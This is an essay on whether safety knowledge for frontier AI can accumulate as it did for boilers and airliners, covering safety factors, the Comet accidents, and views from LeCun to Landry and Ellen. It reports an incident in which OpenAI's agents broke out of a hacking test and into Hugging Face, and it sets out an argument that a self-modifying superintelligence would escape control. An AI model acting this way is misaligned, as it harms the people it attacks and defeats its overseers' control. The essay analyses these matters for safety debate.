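# Does safety knowledge accumulate for advanced AI as it does in mature engineering?

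## How engineering turns failures into safety knowledge

Safety knowledge is what a field knows about how its products fail and how to prevent it. Engineers keep it in theory, written codes, tests and everyday practice. It has been growing for more than a century in the older branches of engineering. Boilers rarely burst now, and airline passengers face a small fraction of the risk they did in the 1960s.

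It is not yet known whether safety knowledge can accumulate in the same way for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Developers train AI systems on data instead of designing them part by part, and they replace each system after a short time. Some systems may also keep learning while people use them. Some researchers expect AI to become safe much as aircraft did, through repeated correction. Others think AI lacks one or more of the conditions that made this possible for aircraft. Knowing how older engineering fields built up safety knowledge helps in judging between these views.

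### Risk, uncertainty and the four groups of safety principles

Decision theorists distinguish risk, where the probability of each possible outcome is known, from uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown or known only roughly, or the outcomes can't even be listed. In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006) gives roulette as an example of risk and the choice between two dinner parties as an example of uncertainty. He argues that nearly every real decision is made under uncertainty, and that engineers who treat probabilities as known have chosen to simplify. Records may give a good failure rate for a familiar component, but the engineer still has to guess whether that rate holds in a new machine. Some things have no meaningful probability beforehand, such as how drivers will respond to better brakes. Drivers have been known to drive faster or brake later.

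The hardest case is the unknown factor, which affects whether a system fails but is missing from its designers' model of the system. Designers can't estimate its probability because nobody has thought of it.

Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, listed 24 principles from the safety literature and sorted them into four groups:

- **Inherently safe design** removes a hazard instead of containing it, for example by replacing a flammable material with a fireproof one.
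- **Safety reserves** make a structure stronger than the expected conditions require. Control engineers do something similar with the stability margin, which allows for differences between a real machine and the model of it.
- **Safe fail** accepts that something will go wrong and limits the harm. A steam boiler has a valve that lets out steam when the pressure climbs too high, and a train has a dead man's handle that stops it if the driver falls asleep.
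- **Procedural safeguards** cover what people do around the machine, such as training, maintenance and inspection.

Hansson argues for keeping a reserve or a backup even when calculations show it to be unnecessary, and uses the *Titanic* as an example. Its hull had sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger. People therefore believed that the ship could not sink, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. If a shipbuilder now presented a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, with an analysis showing that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life saved, Hansson would still fit them, because the analysis may be wrong and going without them would then be disastrous. This is a good argument against leaving out the last barrier, but it gives an engineer less help in deciding how many barriers are enough, since the same doubt applies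 to every calculation.

### The safety factor

A safety factor is the ratio of what a structure can bear to what its designers expect it to bear. It is one form of safety margin, which is any reserve between expected conditions and the conditions under which a system fails. Another is the minimum distance between aircraft in flight. People have probably always built things stronger than necessary, but numerical factors are fairly recent. Hansson traces the earliest recorded use of the term "safety factor" to W. J. M. Rankine's 1858 manual of applied mechanics. In the 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension.

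Suppose a steel hanger holds up part of a floor. Tests on similar hangers give a mean strength of 250 kilonewtons (kN) with a standard deviation of 25 kN. Measurements of the load give a mean of 100 kN with a standard deviation of 30 kN. The safety factor is the mean strength divided by the mean load, or 250/100 = 2.5.

The hanger fails when the load exceeds the strength, so the quantity to study is strength minus load. On average this reserve is 150 kN. If strength and load vary independently, and both follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, then the reserve has a standard deviation of √(25² + 30²) = 39 kN. Engineers divide the first number by the second to get the reliability index, which is the number of standard deviations between the average reserve and zero:

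150 / 39 = 3.84

A normally distributed quantity falls that far below its mean about 6 times in 100,000, and this is the calculated probability of failure.

Suppose much of the spread in the load came from poor records, and better data halve the load's standard deviation to 15 kN. The standard deviation of the reserve then drops to √(25² + 15²) = 29 kN, so an average reserve of 112 kN keeps the index at 3.84. This requires a mean strength of 212 kN, which lowers the safety factor to about 2.1. The builder can use a weaker and cheaper hanger with the same calculated safety.

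Neither distribution contains the unknown factors, however. Suppose that a form of corrosion which nobody has met before takes 50 kN off the strength of every hanger:

| Design | Safety factor | Reliability index | Calculated failure probability | Failure probability with the hidden loss of 50 kN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old data, 250 kN hanger | 2.5 | 3.84 | 6 in 100,000 | 5 in 1,000 |
| Better data, 250 kN hanger | 2.5 | 5.15 | about 1 in 7 million | 3 in 10,000 |
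| Better data, 212 kN hanger | 2.1 | 3.84 | 6 in 100,000 | 17 in 1,000 |

The first and third designs are equally safe in the calculation, but with the corrosion, the third is about three times as likely to fail as the first. Part of the reserve that seemed wasteful given the better data was protecting the floor against corrosion, which the data did not cover.

Even the calculated figure is uncertain, because it depends on the assumed distributions of strength and load. If both are lognormal (skewed, with a longer upper tail) with the same means and standard deviations, the original hanger fails about once in 1,000 cases instead of 6 times in 100,000. Hansson notes that there are often too few test data to tell such distributions apart. The choice makes little difference near the middle of the curve but a large one in the tails, where failures happen. He considers this a major reason why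 engineers still design with safety factors when they would in theory prefer probabilities.

Building codes usually start from cautious values of strength and load instead of means. Clausen and Cantwell, in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, describe a common method. The engineer takes a strength that only 5% of specimens fall below and a load that only 5% of loads exceed, then divides the strength by one partial factor and multiplies the load by another. The design passes if the reduced strength is at least as large as the increased load. For the original hanger, the starting strength is about 209 kN and the starting load about 149 kN, which gives a safety factor of 1.4, compared with 2.5 when calculated from means.

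Hansson lists five sources of failure that safety factors are meant to cover: loads higher than foreseen, material worse than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, possible unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. The first two are ordinary variation, which statistics can often describe. The other three are mistakes in the theory or in its use, and it is hard to correct a calculation for the chance that the calculation itself is wrong.

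More knowledge does not always justify a smaller safety margin. Toxicologists divide the dose that causes no observed harm in animals by safety factors, commonly 10 for the step from animals to people and another 10 for especially sensitive people. Clausen and Cantwell point out that if research showed people to be far more sensitive to a substance than rats are, toxicologists would need a factor larger than 10.

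### Steam boilers and the first codes

Steam boilers were among the first machines for which engineers turned a record of failures into a general code. In the nineteenth century, boilers often burst in factories and on river steamers. Owners ran them above their rated pressure or let the water run low, and makers used poor-quality plate. Some makers also formed the shell by overlapping the two edges of a plate and riveting them together, which left the shell slightly out of round. The joint flexed each time the pressure rose and fell, and a crack could grow inside the overlap, where inspectors could hardly find it.

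On 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. Investigators blamed a hidden crack. Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907 and set up a board to write rules. Other states followed with their own rules, so a boiler that was legal in one state could be illegal in the next. In 1911, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee to draft a common code. Its first edition, dated 1914, required the long seams of larger boilers to have a stronger joint, in which the plate edges meet and straps cover them on both sides. It also set a safety factor of 5 on the breaking strength of the plate.

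The later history of that number resembles the hanger example. As steel, welding and inspection improved, the society lowered the factor to 4 around 1950 and to 3.5 in 1999. It could do this because boilers of different makes fail in similar ways, so a rule about riveted seams drawn from one explosion in Brockton applied to thousands of boilers built by other firms.

### The Comet and what airliner designers learned from it

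The de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner in passenger service on 2 May 1952. To make it profitable, its designers needed a light structure and a cruising height above 35,000 feet, twice that of other airliners at the time. The cabin therefore had to hold a pressure difference about 50% greater than usual. De Havilland knew that it was going beyond previous experience, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), and it exceeded the legal safety margins. British rules required a cabin to be designed for twice its working pressure and tested to one and a third times its working pressure. De Havilland designed for two and a half times the working pressure and tested to twice. The company believed that a cabin which survived such a test undamaged would not later fail from fatigue, the gradual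 cracking of metal under repeated loads. The Air Registration Board, which set the British requirements, and other experts shared this belief.

In May 1953 a Comet broke up in a thunderstorm near Calcutta, killing all 43 people on board. The Indian inquiry blamed gusts or the pilot's handling of the aircraft in the storm, and that is still the official finding. On 10 January 1954 a second Comet broke up near Elba, killing 35 people. De Havilland then modified the fleet against every cause its engineers could imagine. The US Federal Aviation Administration's history, *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, lists these causes as control-surface flutter, gusts, faults in the flying controls, explosive decompression, engine fire, a broken turbine blade and wing fatigue, but not fuselage fatigue. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April a third Comet broke up near Naples with 21 people on board, and the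 authorities withdrew the type's certificate of airworthiness.

Investigators next put a whole Comet fuselage in a water tank and repeatedly pumped water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of successive flights. The aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. After another 1,830 simulated flights, the cabin split at the corner of a squarish escape-hatch window. The investigators used a scale model to work out where the matching part of the Elba wreckage should lie. Within hours of moving to the new area, searchers recovered a piece of the cabin roof with fatigue damage at a window, where the first fracture of the accident had occurred.

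De Havilland had also run a fatigue test. In 1953, after the Comet had entered service, its engineers put a test cabin through 16,000 pressure cycles before it cracked, well past the planned life of 10,000. The Elba aircraft failed after 1,290 flights and the Naples aircraft after 900. The FAA attributes the gap to an earlier strength test, which had taken the same cabin to twice its working pressure. That overload had made the metal at the window corners more resistant to fatigue. No aircraft in service had been overloaded this way, so the fatigue test overstated how long their cabins would last.

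The court of inquiry attributed the Elba accident to fatigue of the pressure cabin. It could not positively determine the cause of the Naples accident because the wreckage lay too deep, the minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1955). Regulators still revised the British requirements in July 1956, making manufacturers carry out fatigue tests on a complete cabin that had not already been used for strength tests.

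Other manufacturers also learned from the accidents. De Havilland had designed the Comet for a "safe life", a number of flights after which the airline must repair or replace critical parts. Cosgrove (1994), in *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation*, credits the lessons of the Comet for the fail-safe features of the Boeing 707 and the Douglas DC-8. In a fail-safe structure, a second part takes up the load when the first one cracks. Current "damage tolerance" rules combine the two ideas by requiring the structure to stay safe with a given amount of damage until the next inspection should find it.

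Engineers had known about fuselage fatigue for more than thirty years, but old aircraft still exposed a gap in what they knew. In 1988 an 18-foot section of the upper fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 in flight. The aircraft had made 89,680 flights, more than any other of its type, and the airline's inspectors had missed the fatigue damage at a joint. Until then, Cosgrove writes, the industry had worked on the principle that an airliner could fly indefinitely with proper inspection. Afterwards the industry's guidelines encouraged airlines to replace some parts periodically.

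The industry learns mostly from smaller faults. An airline that has trouble with a part reports it to the manufacturer, whose engineers change the design and send other operators a service bulletin. If the fault affects safety, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive making the change compulsory.

### How much safer flying has become

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that airline passengers' risk of death per boarding has roughly halved every decade. Worldwide, it fell from one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to MIT News' report on their paper in the *Journal of Air Transport Management*.

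Newer figures come from the industry. The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026), the airlines' trade body, counted one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the fatal accident rate fell 60% between the last two decades, with 31 fatal accidents in 2016–2025. Single-year figures are noisy. IATA counted 394 deaths on board in 2025, about twice the five-year average, and 241 of those were in the crash of Air India flight 171. Boeing excludes this crash from its figures because investigators have not yet classified its cause.

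Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jets into four generations by their technology. Over each generation's last ten years on record, the fatal accident rates were 2.45, 1.11, 0.14 and 0.04 per million flights. Airbus credits much of this decline to particular inventions: cockpit displays and terrain warnings in the third generation, and electronic controls that keep the pilot from flying outside safe limits in the fourth. The first two generations flew in decades with poorer weather forecasts, air traffic control and crew training, so their higher rates alone don't establish that these inventions made jets safer. Comparing the third and fourth generations is fairer because both figures run to 2025, though the jets' routes, operators and ages may differ. The sociologist John Downer puts more weight on how little airliner designs have changed over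 the decades.

Airlines and governments do not apply this knowledge evenly. In 2018–2022, passengers died 36.5 times as often per boarding in the group of countries with the weakest records as in the group with the best. Governments also do not always complete the first step, the investigation. IATA found that they had completed only 63% of the reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 as international rules require, and only 19% in Africa. Even in aviation, the growth of safety knowledge depends on institutions that someone must fund and run.

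### How developers make a frontier AI model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Such a model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions or more. A computer combines the weights with an input, such as a question, to calculate an output, such as an answer. Developers choose the network's layout, the training data and a measure of error, but they don't choose the weights one by one. The weights start out random.

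Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next fragment of a text, across trillions of fragments. After each batch, an algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the prediction error, then shifts each weight in the direction that reduces it. The network acquires grammar, facts and some ability to reason without anyone programming them in. In the second stage, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings of its answers, and on tasks where a program can check the result. Much of the work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, happens in this stage.

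The developers then test the model by giving it standard sets of problems, paying people to provoke it into harmful behaviour, and checking whether it could help with, say, a cyberattack. They correct some of the faults they find with further training and add filters for some of the others. After release, they collect reports of misbehaviour and adjust the model or its filters. Within a year, they usually replace it with a newly trained model, which engineers call a new model generation. Its weights may come from a fresh training run with different data and a different architecture.

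A frontier model is a learning system, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from explicit design and may keep changing in use. The designers of an airliner can state what a window frame is for, what stress it must bear and which rule it has to meet, but nobody can do this for a single weight, because each weight contributes to many unrelated behaviours and most behaviours depend on many weights. Developers write down how they want the whole model to behave, but they have to test how far training has achieved it. Researchers have begun to trace some behaviours to groups of weights, though only for parts of a model. When a model misbehaves, its developers can rarely redesign the faulty part, as aircraft designers did with the Comet's windows. They usually change the training data or the ratings and train again, which can also alter behaviour that had caused no trouble.

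## The view that AI will become safe by repeated refinement

Many people who build AI expect it to become safe through iterative design, which means building a version, correcting what goes wrong and repeating. Their best evidence is the history of engineering. The makers and regulators of the Comet airliner learned of its fatigue problem only from aircraft in service. If the leading aircraft engineers of the 1950s could not show on paper that their aircraft was safe, it seems too much to ask AI developers to do so for systems that nobody has designed yet. Defenders of the view still have to explain why people will have enough time to correct AI's failures, and why those failures will do little enough harm for correction to remain possible. Their explanations differ considerably.

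### LeCun's comparison with the turbojet

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, and was chief AI scientist at Meta until late 2025. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from his years at Meta, he discussed the fear that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work) would escape human control if its makers got it slightly wrong. He compared this to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960 and flying a thousand passengers across the ocean without a test flight. He said that would be stupid, and that AI developers won't work that way either.

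LeCun also argued that airliners became very safe through decades of fine-tuning. Designing a reliable turbojet takes real expertise, and few people could follow an explanation of how engineers did it, though anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for one to blow up. Nobody has a good design for a superintelligence yet, so on this argument it is unsurprising that nobody can explain how to make one safe, just as nobody could have explained how to make turbojets safe before they existed. The lack of an explanation is therefore only weak evidence that the problem has no solution.

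TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's answer saying that thousands of passengers died during the trial and error that made aviation as safe as it is today. A possible reply comes from elsewhere in the interview, where LeCun denied that a slightly faulty system would immediately take over. If he is right, early errors would do limited harm, as airliner crashes do. The three Comet crashes killed 99 people, but the industry survived and could learn from them. If a faulty AI can do no more damage than a faulty airliner, repeated refinement works, though people are harmed along the way.

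The comparison can't establish that the damage will stay so small, but LeCun argues for that separately. He thinks the desire to dominate evolved in social species and has nothing to do with intelligence. He also proposes that engineers hard-wire objectives into the system so that it cannot produce an output that violates its guardrails. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises him as calling such systems safe by construction and comparing their risk to that of carefully engineered and regulated aircraft. He likens writing the guardrails to writing laws for people. But to obey them, a system must predict the results of its actions, and it learns to do this from data. A guardrail against injuring people won't stop an action that the system wrongly predicts will be harmless.

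LeCun repeated the comparison in Seoul on 12 October 2026, telling journalists that developing AI is safer than building jets if developers set proper safety standards (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He added that AI advances gradually and in many fields, so an AI with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear. He was arguing against calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow development.

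Earlier that month, Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked LeCun about recent incidents with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. One was a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that LeCun blamed leaks in the sandboxes, the isolated computing environments in which developers run such agents. According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, he reasoned that the agents did what their designers had built them to do and that better isolation would have prevented the trouble. To LeCun, this was an engineering fault with a routine fix, like the corner of the Comet's window.

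The comparison with jet engines also fits LeCun's plans poorly. Jet engineers spent decades improving one basic type of engine, but he does not want to refine the present AI design. At Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, he argued that large language models, the text-predicting networks behind today's chatbots, are not a viable path to humanlike intelligence, as Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) reports. According to a summary of a talk in Davos that January, Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), he called agents built on such models "a recipe for disaster". Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that his company is developing "world models", which predict the consequences of actions and choose between them. If the AI industry follows LeCun to a new type of system, it can keep what it has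 learned about sandboxes, but much of what it knows about the behaviour of language models may no longer apply.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there is time to learn because people adopt technology slowly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2025) distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building products, and using those products. Methods can improve very fast, but they argue that most of the benefits and harms come with use, which spreads over decades because organisations have to change how they work. Electric power took about 40 years to show up in productivity figures because factory owners first had to rebuild their factories around it.

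They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. In earlier work, they examined about 50 applications that institutions use to predict what individuals will do, for example to assess the risk of crime or child maltreatment. Most used simple statistical formulas that were decades old, and none used modern methods such as those behind chatbots. One reason is that complex models fail in ways that testing misses. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found.

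Self-driving cars show how caution slows learning. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better than any human at chess in a few hours by playing against itself. A car company also improves its software with data from each round of driving, but it cannot put unproven cars on large numbers of streets to get the data faster, and the process has taken more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor add that cautious companies did better in the market. Waymo drove conservatively and came to lead the industry, while Cruise lost its licence after taking more risks and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe that the companies' safety records caused these results, though a handful of companies is too few to establish that.

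Because they doubt that anyone can predict which failures are coming, they would have governments put resilience first, meaning the capacity to limit harm and recover from it whatever its source. Many of the tools already exist in other fields. A circuit breaker stops a system when it crosses a set threshold, and "least privilege" gives a program access only to what its task requires. Stock exchanges introduced new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse of prices in which automated trading probably played a part. These measures fall under the principles that Möller and Hansson called safe fail, and none of them requires anyone to foresee the particular fault.

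Narayanan and Kapoor describe ways that repeated refinement could fail to make AI safe. Competition might be so intense that the usual pressures for safety fail, or one firm's AI might run so many devices that its failure would be catastrophic. They exclude military AI from their analysis. They also assume that AI will not become much more capable than people who have AI to help them, and that people would find AI far harder to control without that help.

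The July attack on Hugging Face is a problem for the argument from slow adoption. The evaluation group METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken in during a test of their hacking ability. The harm did not depend on any hospital or bank adopting the system. Slow adoption protects people from faults in products, but much less from a system that can do damage from inside its developer's own test environment.

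### OpenAI's case for learning from each release

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) is based on the premise that AI progress is continuous. OpenAI used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at all intellectual tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump. Before such a jump, developers can only practise by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, which OpenAI says it did in 2019 when it held back its language model GPT-2. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If so, the system people use today is the best source of lessons about the next one, and releasing it helps safety because users find faults that the laboratory missed and society gets used to each step before the next.

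OpenAI calls this repeated refinement iterative deployment. It also stacks defences, a practice borrowed from aviation and nuclear power, so that harm occurs only if safety training, monitoring and security all fail. If three defences each let through one attack in ten and fail independently, together they would let through one in a thousand. A new method of attack that defeats several defences at once removes most of that advantage.

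Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and worked there when it released GPT-2, disputed the post's history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each stage, and that nobody based this caution on a belief in sudden jumps. GPT-2 was therefore an early case of iterative deployment. He was more worried that OpenAI, by treating the earlier caution as a mistake, was suggesting that people need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they may stop a release. Brundage praised most of the post, and his objections do not refute the premise of continuous progress, but iterative deployment only makes systems safer if evidence of problems can delay the next iteration.

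Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative questioned the premise. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when developers release often and change little each time, and that OpenAI's systems may differ a good deal from their predecessors. Even steady progress can produce abrupt changes in what a system can do. Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps, each with an independent chance of failure, and the agent cannot recover from a mistake. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in about three attempts out of five. Developers who watched only the weaker agent would see very few completed attacks to learn from.

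OpenAI concedes part of this, describing insights from earlier models as useful but "not definitive" for later systems and training methods. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI would test the model in secure settings or restrict it to trusted users. OpenAI would then have no experience from ordinary release of the systems it considered most dangerous.

### Achiam's proposal for written specifications

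Joshua Achiam, who later became OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote on Twitter in 2021 that AI would become safe if its developers adopted the safety practices common in other engineering professions. He thought that rejecting those practices wholesale was one of the dumbest mistakes very smart people had ever made. The next year he called for specifications, hundreds of pages long, of the behaviour required in each area of application and the acceptable error tolerances. Steven Byrnes quotes both statements in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* and replies that nobody can specify in advance the work of a machine whose value lies in having new ideas.

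Developers of today's chatbots have largely put the proposal into practice. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and trains them to follow written policies. One commenter on Byrnes's post noted that much of the laboratories' safety work is writing such specifications, which get longer as the models become more capable.

The tolerances are the more demanding part of Achiam's proposal. If a rule allows dangerous advice in at most one of 10,000 medical conversations, a tester can measure the rate and reject a model that exceeds it. A rule that a model should avoid dangerous medical advice gives the tester no such threshold. The first boiler code also set a number, but its writers could draw on decades of bursting boilers and knew how a stronger plate would affect the risk. AI developers would need comparable records to choose a sensible tolerance, and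 they would also need a training method that reliably meets it.

### Economic growth and the willingness to pay for safety

The economic version of the view applies to dangerous technology in general. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. Their hazard rate, δ, is the probability of such a catastrophe per unit of time:

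δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

A is the level of technology, which also determines the most that society could consume. Society consumes a share x of that maximum and gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by forgoing risky production methods. The constant δ̄ scales the hazard. A 1% rise in A increases the hazard by about α%, and a 1% cut in x reduces it by about β%.

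Suppose technology doubles. The first hazard column below uses the exponents from the paper's simulation, and the second breaks the rule that β must be larger than α:

| What society does with the gain | Consumption | Hazard if α = 1, β = 2 | Hazard if α = 3, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumes the same share as before | 2 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| Consumes 71% of its former share | 1.4 times | unchanged | 4 times |
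| Spends the whole gain on safety | unchanged | half | 2 times |

Whether society gives up consumption for safety depends on a third exponent, γ, which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value as people grow richer. A planner will reduce consumption until 1% more of it is worth as much as the harm from a 1% higher hazard. The value of 1% more consumption is proportional to C^(1−γ), where C is consumption, and the harm from a 1% higher hazard is proportional to the hazard times the value of civilisation's future. If γ is greater than 1, the value of the future levels off in the long run, so the hazard has to fall in proportion to C^(1−γ). Societies accept new risks while they are poor and need the goods, but give up more consumption for safety as they grow richer, because they have less use for more goods and more to lose. The hazard therefore rises and later falls, a pattern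 that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve for pollution. Civilisation has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is greater than 1.

In the paper's simulation, γ is 1.5 and technology grows by 2% a year. The hazard is about 0.1% a year today, rises for another 25 years or so, and then declines. Civilisation's chance of survival from now on is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap forward in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would spend less time at each dangerous level. The decline in the hazard is slow. The paper's formula gives a long-run fall of 0.4% a year, which halves the hazard about every 170 years, whereas the risk to airline passengers has halved roughly every decade. Only about 3 percentage points of the 35% chance of catastrophe come before the hazard peaks.

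The result depends most on the assumption that β is greater than α. Trammell and Aschenbrenner can cite economic studies in favour of a γ above 1, but they assume that β is greater than α, noting that otherwise a catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. This assumption means that society can always lower the risk by spending its latest gains on safety, which it can do only if someone knows which safety measures are needed. De Havilland did not know this when it built the Comet. Aschenbrenner's earlier model, in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), has separate sectors for consumption and safety, but it also allows for cases in which risk grows so strongly with the size of the economy that no policy can prevent a catastrophe.

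The model also depends on a planner who can act for everyone. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019) objected that fear of being conquered can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they become. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that a powerful AI whose values are fixed before anyone recognises the danger might never take the necessary measures.

James Pethokoukis, in *AI acceleration* (Faster, please!), nevertheless drew on the model to argue that slowing AI may be the biggest risk. The paper behind the model gives this limited support, because its main result is about all technologies accelerating together, not one advancing faster than the others. The effect of speed is also ambiguous when the danger comes from developing new technology rather than from living with it. In the newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude more cautiously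 that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

Two models from late 2026 apply the same reasoning to AI and include safety knowledge explicitly. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), research adds to a stock of knowledge S, and the hazard is

e^(−S) × (state risk + step risk)

State risk comes from running systems at the current level of capability, and step risk from moving to a higher one. During a pause, step risk disappears, while state risk continues but falls as researchers learn more. A year of safety research at the reference rate multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36. That rate comes from fitting the model to a judgement about risk, since nobody has measured it. The equation also assumes that knowledge never goes out of date. If some lessons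 applied only to the generation of AI systems they came from, the stock of safety knowledge, S, would drop whenever developers replaced their systems, and the same research would reduce risk by less.

### What the view needs to be true

Refinement made aircraft safer because their failures had certain properties. AI failures would need to have them too:

- They must be visible. Nobody could overlook the loss of a Comet. The fault in Epic's sepsis tool came to light because doctors eventually learn which patients had sepsis, but people who ask an AI for answers that they can't check may never discover its errors.
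- They must be survivable. The authorities could ground the Comets while investigators looked for the cause. Developers need to be able to stop a faulty AI system in the same way, before it has done harm that nobody can repair.
- They must be informative about the next system. Boeing and Douglas could use the lessons of the Comet because their own jets had pressurised metal cabins and would undergo the same cycles of stress. AI developers need something that stays as constant from one model generation to the next.

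## The view that a learning system never runs out of unknown factors

Repeated refinement depends on people understanding a failure soon enough to prevent the next one. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), doubted that people could do this with machines that learn. Later writers with similar doubts argued that safety knowledge can never catch up with a system that keeps changing itself.

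### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), Wiener rejected the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. His main example was a checkers program that chose its moves by giving numerical weights to factors such as the value of the pieces and their freedom to move. From time to time it stopped playing, reviewed its past games and changed the weights to those that best matched the games won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer.

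Wiener thought that people could probably understand any machine eventually, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task. Similarly, a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work. Operators may also lack the information they need to step in. Wiener compared such operators to patients with ataxia, who have sound muscles but cannot stand because they can't feel the position of their limbs.

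He also saw that experience goes out of date. Chess players study old games, but these lose value as chess theory develops. His extreme case was push-button war, where nobody could train a machine on real wars because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would change before enough experience had accumulated. The machine's makers would have to use war games instead. If the scoring differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive.

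Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program at IBM, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from rare malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* includes his argument that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. The exchange reached the newspapers, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a headline about IBM experts who saw no threat from electronic brains.

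Samuel kept to this view. Samuel (1962) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" in comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers. But he admitted that Wiener's confidence in 1952 had rested on computers being far less complex than brains, and that new chips had narrowed the gap. The lack of trouble up to 1981 is weak evidence, since few learning programs then controlled anything important.

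The two men disagreed less about the checkers program than it seems. As Samuel said, its weights all followed from his instructions and the recorded games, but he could not foresee them, and the program beat him. A designer can be the source of a behaviour without knowing about it. In the same way, the Comet's fatigue cracks came from de Havilland's design, though the company did not foresee them.

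### Landry and Ellen's argument

Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of the research programme AI Safety Camp, go further than Wiener. They argue that any superintelligence that maintains and modifies itself will eventually escape control. Will Petillo summarised their case in the post *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*. Ellen helped edit the post, and both Ellen and Landry answered critics in the comments.

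One comment there compares AI with older branches of engineering. It is almost certainly Landry's, because its wording and reasoning closely match those of another comment that a participant attributes to him. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument is:

1. Controlling a system requires a model of the system and its surroundings, and every model leaves something out.
2. Every engineering disaster reveals a factor that the model left out and that turned out to matter.
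3. In other fields, engineers learn about these factors, so fewer remain and control gets easier.
4. A superintelligence is itself learning. As it changes, it keeps creating factors that nobody has met before.
5. Therefore nobody can assume, at any time in the future, that the number of relevant unknown factors will fall.

Landry's example is the panel that blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. Two earlier 737 MAX crashes had already given Boeing and its regulator strong reason to tighten their controls. He suggests that a worker may have forgotten some bolts because of a text message, and that an inspector may have had a bad morning, but no model of the aircraft includes such things. Adding another layer of control does not solve the problem, because its designers must also decide what to leave out.

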